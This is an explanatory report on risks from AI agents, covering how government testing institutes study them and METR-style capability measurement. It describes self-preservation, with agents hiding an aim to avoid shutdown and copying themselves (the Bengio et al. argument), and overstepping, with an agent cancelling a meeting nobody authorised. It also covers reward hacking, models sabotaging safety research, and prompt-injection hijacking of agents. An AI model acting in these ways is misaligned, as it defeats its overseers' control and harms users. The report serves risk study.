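# Risks from AI agents and why a government safety institute would prioritise them

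## AI agents and the government institutes that test them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools and run in a loop, so that it can plan and act over many steps towards a goal. Agents write and test software, browse websites, operate ordinary computer programs and make purchases. A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do about it, whereas other software carries out an agent's output straight away, often before anyone has read it. This saves people a great deal of work, but it also means that a mistake or a malicious instruction can turn into an action without anyone checking it first. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that agents had already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers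 add to stop harmful use).

Several governments now run institutes that test and study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British and American institutes both date from November 2023. Whether such an institute should prioritise risks from agents over other risks depends on what agents are, how much independence people give them, and what the institute is for.

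### From a model to an agent

The *model*, which most people have encountered through chatbots, is a large neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself, it cannot send an email or look up a train time. A *tool* is any software or hardware that the model can operate by writing a request in an agreed format, such as a web search, a calculator, a payment form or a robotic arm.

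The *scaffold* is an ordinary program that connects the model to its tools. It sends the model the goal, a description of each available tool and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with either a tool request or a final answer. If the reply is a request, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or a person stops it. The model, tools and scaffold together make up the agent, and one complete attempt at a task is a *run*.

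*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), came out of a workshop with about 140 experts. It sorts agents' tools by purpose into those for perception (a database, an internet search), reasoning (a scratchpad, a simulation, a memory) and action (logging in to an account, running code, phoning someone, passing work to another agent). Most of the concern about agents is about the action tools, because they directly affect the agent's surroundings.

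In a harmless task, a user might ask an agent to book a return flight from Manchester to Lisbon, out on Friday and back on Monday, for less than £250. The model first plans by writing out steps such as checking the user's calendar, searching for flights, comparing them and paying. It then acts by requesting the calendar tool. The scaffold runs the tool, and the model observes the result, a meeting that lasts until 3pm on Friday. The model revises its plan to exclude morning flights. On the next turns of the loop, it searches, finds an evening flight for £210, opens the airline's website, fills in the passenger's name and reaches the payment page, where a baggage fee has raised the total to £262. The model now has to revise its plan again. The agent could look for another flight, leave out the bag, or ask the user whether £262 is acceptable. It could also pay without asking, on the reasoning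 that the user cares more about getting to Lisbon than about £12.

A person could step in at several places:

- before the run, by reading and approving the plan;
- at every tool request, if the scaffold holds each one until the user agrees, which is safe but tedious when a booking takes thirty requests;
- only at the requests that matter, which here means the payment;
- at any moment, by watching the run and pressing stop;
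- afterwards, by reading the confirmation email, when a non-refundable ticket leaves little to decide.

The model and the tools are the same in every one of these arrangements. What differs is how someone has set up the scaffold.

Testers also have to examine an agent's whole run, because a correct result can hide mistakes made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has co-written a paper on how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He said older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, which can miss a huge mistake among the steps. For instance, the agent might have bought a wrong ticket before buying the right one.

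The US government uses a similar definition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a public consultation from January 2026, defines an "AI agent system" as having at least one generative AI model and a scaffold that gives the model or models "tools to take a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" distinguishes agents from conventional booking scripts, which also fill in forms and pay but follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on what it has just observed. NIST also counts a group of sub-agents, with software to coordinate them, as an agent system.

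The consultation was narrower than the definition. NIST asked only about systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, not ordinary chatbots or systems that just retrieve documents to answer a question. It also excluded the deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks, a large part of the risk that other government bodies study.

NIST's definition has no minimum level of independence. NIST says people can deploy agents "with little to no human oversight", but a system that waits for approval at each step is also an agent.

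### Autonomy as a matter of degree

*Autonomy* is how much an agent does, and with what consequences, before a human must approve or can intervene. It has at least four parts, which can vary independently, so an agent can have more autonomy in one respect than in another.

Task length is the most visible. The Lisbon booking takes a few minutes. An agent told to handle a sales team's travel for three months would make hundreds of decisions, and a misreading in the first week could affect every later decision. Researchers often express length as the time a skilled person would need for the same task, since an agent's own speed is a poor measure of how hard the task is.

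Permissions determine what the agent can access. NIST's workshop write-up arranges them in a grid, by whether a tool can only read or can also write (change something), and by whether the agent works among trusted material or among material that anybody could have put there, such as the open web.

| | Read only | Limited write access | Full write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Answering questions from a fixed store of documents | Operating one application through its own interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
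| **Untrusted environment** | Researching a question across the open web | Using a web browser | Using a whole computer |

The booking agent belongs in the lower middle cell because it can fill in forms on websites that its user does not control, but cannot install software or delete files. Giving it access to the user's entire desktop would move it one cell to the right, even if the model stayed the same.

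Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on the world as much as on the agent. An unpaid reservation lapses by itself, a refundable ticket can be cancelled with a phone call, and cancelling a non-refundable ticket means losing the fare. Participants in the workshop also distinguished actions whose effects linger or compound from those with no lasting effects. In its 2026 consultation, NIST asked how far people had got in practice with undoing or rolling back an agent's actions, which suggests that the agency did not consider the matter settled.

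NIST mentions human approval of consequential actions as one possible control, but it is hard to determine how much review a given arrangement provides. A user who approves requests without reading them is not reviewing them, and checking an action afterwards helps only if someone can still undo it. Review also depends on the choice of tool. Some tools leave logs or transcripts that a reviewer can read, while others, as NIST noted after the workshop, need new methods before anyone can observe their effects.

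Because these parts vary independently, two agents can both look highly autonomous for different reasons. One might spend a week summarising a public archive, unsupervised but unable to change anything. Another might make a single bank transfer that nobody can reverse. The transfer is more worrying, even though the task is much shorter. Autonomy is also separate from capability, since a developer can limit a very capable model to one read-only tool or give a weak model administrator rights.

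The workshop participants used "autonomy" more narrowly, to mean the discretion an agent has in using a tool without user intervention, and classified access and reversibility separately. The broader sense that includes all three is more useful for discussing harm, because harm depends on consequences as well as discretion.

### The UK AI Security Institute

According to Kapoor, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Developers test their own systems, and the government institutes exist partly to test them independently.

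The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI Safety Summit. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). The new name came with a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development, according to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*.

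The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body, not a regulator, and has no power to license a model or block its release. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The website also places AISI within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though this may be out of date, since the Commons committee quoted above now scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's researchers test models before and after release, work on reducing the risks they find, and share results with ministers, allied governments and developers. When AISI's flagship publication, the first Frontier AI Trends Report, came out in December 2025, the government described it in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* as evidence for decision makers,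 not as a set of policy recommendations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, rate AISI as highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill came under strain in the autumn of 2026. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports the same month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

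Accounts differ on how serious the gap in access was. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked such models for every testing body outside the US, while the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. On either account, Britain depends on others for access to the models. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards and wants a separate regulator to hold such powers.

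Money is less of a problem. The 2025 Spending Review allotted AISI £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), and a September 2026 column in Mint, *AI oversight*, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### The US centre and the international network

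The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, also began in November 2023, inside NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on US competitiveness and foreign threats. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called this a sharp departure from the Biden administration's approach.

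The centre has since changed its name again, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches an order President Trump signed in late September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the term covers exactly the technologies US law already defines as AI. The new name therefore does not mean there is a new kind of system to study. The centre's main publications on agents use the older acronym, CAISI.

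CAISI evaluates models for capabilities that could threaten national security, with a stated focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and works with NIST on voluntary standards. Like AISI, it gets models by agreement. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could measure the models' underlying capabilities.

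CAISI's position became unsettled during 2026. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt seems to have been partial or delayed, because NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The Associated Press reported that one director lost the job within days of his appointment in April and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others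 thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report that WSOC-TV (2026) carried on 30 November. Other figures roughly agree. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, between eight and nine times CAISI's budget. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts CAISI's budget at roughly one-tenth of AISI's. AISI's extra £120 million should widen the gap.

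By late 2024, ten such bodies had joined an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI hoped the members would work out together how to measure and reduce AI risks, and get used to cooperating on the science.

### How AISI chooses its priorities

A team of a hundred or so researchers cannot study every risk from AI. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute names three factors that it draws on when it decides what to work on:

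1. The risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or poses a threat to national security.
2. The most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse.
3. A government-backed research organisation is the body best placed to deliver the solutions.

AISI presents these as some of the factors it considers, assigns them no weights, and does not specify whether a risk has to meet all three. Its wording is also inconsistent in a way that could matter for borderline cases. The factor covering harm and national security joins the two with "or", but AISI later describes its chosen domains as risks with the potential to cause severe and widespread harm *and* pose threats to national security, which is a stricter test that fewer risks would pass.

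The agenda has six risk domains. Cyber Misuse covers the use of AI in attacks on or through computer systems. Dual-use Science covers scientific abilities that help beneficial research but could also be misused; AISI omits the details of that work from the public document. Criminal Misuse covers other crimes. Societal Resilience deals with the effects of wide deployment on the economy and institutions, and Human Influence deals with the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. Autonomous Systems covers misuse that escalates out of control and "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". AISI says the list may change as evidence comes in from governments and elsewhere.

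The Autonomous Systems team studies whether models could cause catastrophic harm and whether they would be inclined to, and these questions need different tests. A *capability test* measures what an agent can do at its best. A *conduct test*, which AISI calls a propensity evaluation, measures what an agent does when it could break its instructions or cause harm.

AISI's work on agents is spread across several teams, and none of the six domains is called "agents". The cyber researchers use expert testers to find out how little human input an agent needs to complete a task. The societal resilience researchers plan to model how interactions among many agents affect markets and communications. The safeguards team built a public benchmark that measures whether agents refuse harmful tasks, and AISI now uses it to test frontier models before release.

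## How greater independence could lead to harm

Research on agents describes five main routes to the harms that AISI's teams study: a malicious person delegates work to an agent, an outsider takes over somebody else's agent, an agent oversteps its instructions, several agents interact badly, or people lose the ability to correct or stop a system. Some of these can happen even when everyone involved means well. In each case, greater autonomy removes a person who would otherwise have had to do some of the work, or who could have stopped it.

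Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made a general version of this argument before agents were in wide use. They named four characteristics that make a system more "agentic", especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- *directness of impact*, how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
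- *goal-directedness*, how far it behaves as though its designers built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*, how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic, which saves the user the work of choosing the papers but also removes their control over the choice. Chan and colleagues do not count a factory robot as agentic because, although it may work for long periods without an operator, it does only the job its designers laid out.

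Developers have a commercial reason to build systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. An agent that needs less supervision costs less to run, and one that is free to choose its methods can find better ones than a person would have thought of. Chan and colleagues cite a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, that looked baffling at the time. But the same freedom lets a system find methods that its operator would have forbidden. Chan and colleagues insist that the responsibility still lies with people.

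### A malicious person delegates the work

A criminal who wants to break into a company's network or defraud thousands of people usually needs more skills than one person has. The criminal has to recruit accomplices to carry out a long series of technical steps. Accomplices expect to be paid, and some refuse or go to the police. If an AI agent can plan and carry out the technical steps, the criminal doesn't need to recruit anyone. A chatbot helps less, because the criminal still has to carry out its advice.

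Software is also easy to copy. Someone with one capable agent can run a hundred copies, limited mainly by the cost of computing, which is far easier than finding a hundred skilled accomplices. Human accomplices can refuse to help, so when agents replace them, the developer's safeguards have to provide that check.

An agent that writes convincing fraudulent messages may still leave a criminal to collect and hide the money. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute plans to break criminal schemes down into "load bearing activities", the steps on which a scheme depends, and to look for those where AI might help most. It also studies how much expertise a person needs to use a model for cyberattacks, and expects to compare less skilled people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. A model that helps experts a great deal but novices very little would make existing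 criminals more dangerous without creating many new ones.

### An outsider hijacks a well-meant agent

In *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The user gives the agent an ordinary task and access to private files or a payment card. When the agent reads the attacker's material, the model treats part of it as an instruction, and the agent carries it out with the user's permissions. This can happen because the model receives both the user's goal and the attacker's material as text in the same record.

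Greater autonomy lets an agent act on what it reads before the user can step in. If a stranger has put instructions on a hotel's web page, a person would ignore them, but an agent might be misled into following them and send the user's files before the user looks at the screen.

Refusal training helps less here than against a criminal user, because an honest user often wants the agent to send a file or make a payment. AISI warns that attackers could gain control of the actions or goals of "otherwise benign AI systems", leading to leaks of sensitive information or attacks that disable critical AI systems. The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on the agent's permissions. An attacker gains very little from an agent that can read public pages but has no private data and no way to send anything out.

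### An agent uses means that nobody authorised

An agent can also cause harm when its user is honest and nobody is attacking it, because the goal it is given may leave something out. The user who wanted a flight to Lisbon for less than £250 did not add "and leave my Friday meeting alone", because a human assistant would have known that. If the calendar tool can write as well as read, the agent could cancel the meeting so that the user can take a cheaper afternoon flight. If the agent had to wait for approval of every request, the user would see this plan and refuse. If it had to ask only before paying, the user would be shown a cheap ticket and find out about the meeting later. Cancelling the meeting would be an *unsanctioned action*, meaning one outside what the agent's operator authorised.

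In a related failure, which researchers call *reward hacking*, a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Chan and colleagues describe a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in circles for ever instead of finishing the race. Greater ability can make this worse, because a more capable system is better at finding loopholes. Chan and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking increased abruptly with larger models or longer training.

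The paper also discusses *instrumental goals*, such as gaining money or influence over other people, which are useful steps towards many different ends. In a 2022 experiment it cites, more training by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error with rewards) made a language model more likely to express such goals, including persuading its operator not to shut it off. The paper cautions that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it. The cases the Commons committee listed are stronger evidence for this route because they concern actions.

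### Several agents produce what none was told to do

Two owners can each give their agent a sensible instruction and still get a result that neither wanted, because each agent's response builds on the other's and no person checks the results in between. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon adjusted their prices in response to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. A bookseller setting prices by hand would have stopped long before that.

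Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that risks from interacting agents need separate study, because making each agent safe does not make the group safe. They distinguish three kinds of failure by the agents' goals and how people intend the agents to behave. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that is worse for everyone than it needed to be. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. More capable models should be better at coordinating, but they may make conflict and collusion worse, since in those cases the agents' goals are part of the problem.

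Researchers tested miscoordination with two language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The rules differed on which way to move for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary versions of the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers deliberately chose incompatible rules, so the experiment shows how such a failure can happen but not how often it would happen on real roads.

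There is evidence from actual markets that pricing software can collude. German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with more than one seller. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted to keep prices high without needing instructions to collude. Software's role in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, is less clear. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

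None of these pricing and trading programs was an AI agent built on a language model, so they support the argument only by analogy. The analogy could overstate or understate the risk. A modern agent might recognise that $24 million is an absurd price for a textbook, or it might be much better at finding a profitable way to collude. Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility that a group of agents could develop goals or abilities that no member has. In early 2025 they knew of no case of this among advanced AI agents, and they called their discussion speculative.

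### Humans lose control

*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes it as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out how this could happen with agents that surpass humans. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

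1. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so the goal they give it will have gaps. Even if the goal were perfect, the system might learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training and testing but not afterwards.
2. For almost any goal, it helps to keep running and to gain resources and influence. A capable agent may therefore try to avoid being shut down, without malice and without anyone having asked it to.
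3. While people can still stop the agent, hiding this aim is its best strategy.
4. Once the agent is good enough at tasks such as hacking and persuasion, it could copy itself onto as many computers as it can get access to. Switching off one machine would no longer stop it.

Autonomy matters most at the fourth step, since a system that cannot act cannot copy itself, however intelligent it is. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what a system knows about, what it can do or how far ahead it can plan. They also propose building a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They concede that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. Ordinary scaffolds run this same loop, so the proposal depends on controlling how people use the system as well as how developers build it.

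People could also lose control of AI agents by using them for AI research. If agents design and train the next models while people check less and less of the work, a flaw or an unwanted goal could pass from one generation to the next. AISI expects to investigate one version of this problem, in which models sabotage safety research delegated to them.

Chan and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a rogue system. Companies and governments hand one function after another to AI, each time for good commercial or practical reasons, and no single handover seems important enough to resist. Eventually the public can no longer understand or change the decisions that govern it.

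The faster version depends on two disputed claims: that training will give agents a lasting tendency to preserve themselves, and that they will be able to act on it before people know how to restrain them. Some people hope that humans and advanced AI could instead reach an arrangement that benefits both. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an arrangement would probably last only until the AI could be sure of winning a conflict.

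### How AISI turns the routes into tests

AISI's Autonomous Systems team adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One is *fault tree analysis*, in which the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through everything that could cause it, noting whether the causes must occur together ("and") or any one is enough ("or").

Suppose the unwanted event is that the Lisbon traveller loses money on a ticket for the wrong day. For that to happen, all three of the following must be true (the probabilities are made up):

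- The agent selects the wrong day, for either of two reasons:
  - it misreads the calendar (1 booking in 100), *or*
  - it fails to notice that the airline's website has changed the date (1 booking in 100);
- *and* the user approves the payment without spotting the mistake (3 times in 10);
- *and* the airline refuses a refund (1 time in 2).

The chance that the agent makes at least one of the two mistakes is just under 2%. Multiplying that by 0.3 and 0.5 gives about 0.3%, or 3 bookings in 1,000. If the agent pays without asking for approval, the figure rises to about 10 in 1,000, even though the agent makes no more mistakes. The tree also shows where to intervene, since allowing the agent to buy only refundable tickets would make this loss impossible.

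The approval figure deserves the most suspicion, because people who trust a system may stop checking it. Hammond and colleagues mention an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but decided to trust it.

Fault trees work best when something breaks. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), the analyst instead studies how the parts of a system control one another, by mapping who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or if it stopped too soon or continued too long. In the Lisbon example, the user might approve a fare of £210 too early, before the website adds the baggage fee, and the agent then pays £262.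 Nothing has broken in this case, because the user read the price correctly, the website charged its normal fee and the agent had approval to pay.

*Engineering a safer world*, an essay by a researcher who modelled loss-of-control risks at AISI in 2024, argues that safety is a property of a whole system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to cases ranging from an AI system that quickly copies itself out of its developer's control to a gradual loss of human influence. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a systematic method is less likely to miss an important danger than an unstructured discussion.

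To test for a dangerous ability, AISI divides it into smaller ones. Booking a trip without help, for instance, is a harmless ability that requires an agent to read a calendar, compare flights, fill in a form and pay. The last two both depend on operating a web page. AISI draws such dependencies as a network (a directed acyclic graph, in which the arrows never lead back to where they began). It then writes tests for each smaller ability, often using mock websites and computer networks. For self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself across the internet, AISI built a set of 50 tasks.

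A model cannot yet cause a given harm if it lacks an ability that the harm requires. Before it was renamed in February 2025, AISI applied this reasoning to irreversible loss of control. It considered capability tests sufficient evidence because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. This reasoning no longer holds once models acquire those abilities. Even then, an agent that passes every small test may be unable to combine its abilities, since a long task gives it many chances to fail.

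### Long tasks and large numbers

If every step in a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
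|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement that looks trivial on a single step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds. This helps people who use agents to book travel, but it also helps attackers. An attacker may not need the improvement if they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 90% of the time.

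The steps of a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a date early on may repeat the mistake in everything that follows. Failures may also cluster in certain tasks. If an agent fails every step of 1 task in 100 and completes the rest perfectly, its average success rate is 99% per step and also 99% for whole tasks. Agents will do better than the table suggests if they notice and correct their mistakes, and worse if they become confused as their record grows longer. Hammond and colleagues measured one kind of accumulating error by having a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. The share of factual questions that a model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

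The number of tasks matters as well as their length. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and take an unsanctioned action in 1 of every 100,000. That makes 100 unsanctioned actions a day, or 36,500 a year. Most might be as minor as spending an extra £12 on a plane ticket. A tester who observed 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions, and would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. AISI acknowledges that conduct tests will need new techniques for finding behaviour this rare.

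These failures are not independent of each other either. Hammond and colleagues point out that many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar models, and so share the same weaknesses. The average of 100 failures a day could then consist of many days with few failures and one on which a faulty update affects thousands of users. An institution that could easily handle 100 separate complaints might struggle with thousands at once.

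### What threat analysis cannot settle

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into working out how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and severe each path is. Describing a path does only the first. A fault tree can help with the second if engineers have long records of how often each part fails, but if they have to guess those rates, the result is also a guess, however precise it looks.

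*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) concludes that the usual risk calculation fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no established way to divide the path to loss of control into steps and quantify them, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of AI behaviour are still too immature to make up for the missing evidence. The paper also rules out fault trees, partly because they are used to find a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have.

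Bengio and colleagues agree that the likelihood is unknown and base their argument on severity. They argue that if the worst outcome could include human extinction and nobody has shown it to be impossible, developers should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Those estimates are opinions, because the researchers also have no past cases to count. Someone could accept that every step in the argument is possible and still consider the whole sequence too unlikely to deserve much public money.

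The other routes are easier to check because investigators can count reported frauds, hijacked agents and unsanctioned actions. Investigators can't count catastrophic losses of control this way, so estimates of that risk have to rely on evidence about the earlier steps, such as whether agents can copy themselves and whether they resist being shut down.

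## Tests of what agents can do without help

In a capability test, the testers give an agent a goal and some tools, leave it to work without help, and record whether it succeeds. A success shows that the agent can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows less, because the agent might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more computing power. The results are therefore a lower bound on ability under those conditions. They do not show what people will do with the ability, or how well it would hold up against obstacles that the testers left out.

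### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% success, using more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the method works like this:

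1. METR has people do the tasks and records how long they take.
2. It runs the agent about eight times on each task.
3. For each model, it fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped line) that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

Using the logarithm means that every doubling of task length counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and k = 1, the curve gives these chances:

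| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

This agent's 80% horizon is one hour. If its success rate declined more gradually as tasks got longer (k = 0.5), its 50% horizon would still be four hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. The 50% horizon alone is therefore a poor measure of how far anyone could rely on the agent.

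### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% time horizons up to February 2026. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
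| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

The last two figures are much less certain than the others. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves to find where the curve crosses 50%, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what the tasks could measure.

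From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, an average doubling time of 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours. The noise leaves a lot of uncertainty about what Opus 4.6 can do, but it keeps the long-run pace within a fairly narrow range.

In January 2026, METR (2026) also moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. It warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices like these as fewer tasks remained that models could not do.

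Doubling the length of tasks that AI models can complete may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 was a smaller advance than it looks, because most of it fell within that range. The rise since then was a larger advance.

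Critics also doubt whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, though, if they were slower by the same factor on short and long tasks.

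METR has since tried to address some of these criticisms. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new test set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

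### How fast hacking skills are improving

AISI applies the same method to cyberattacks, most fully in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Each of its "narrow" cyber tasks requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports each model's horizon at 80% success; Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

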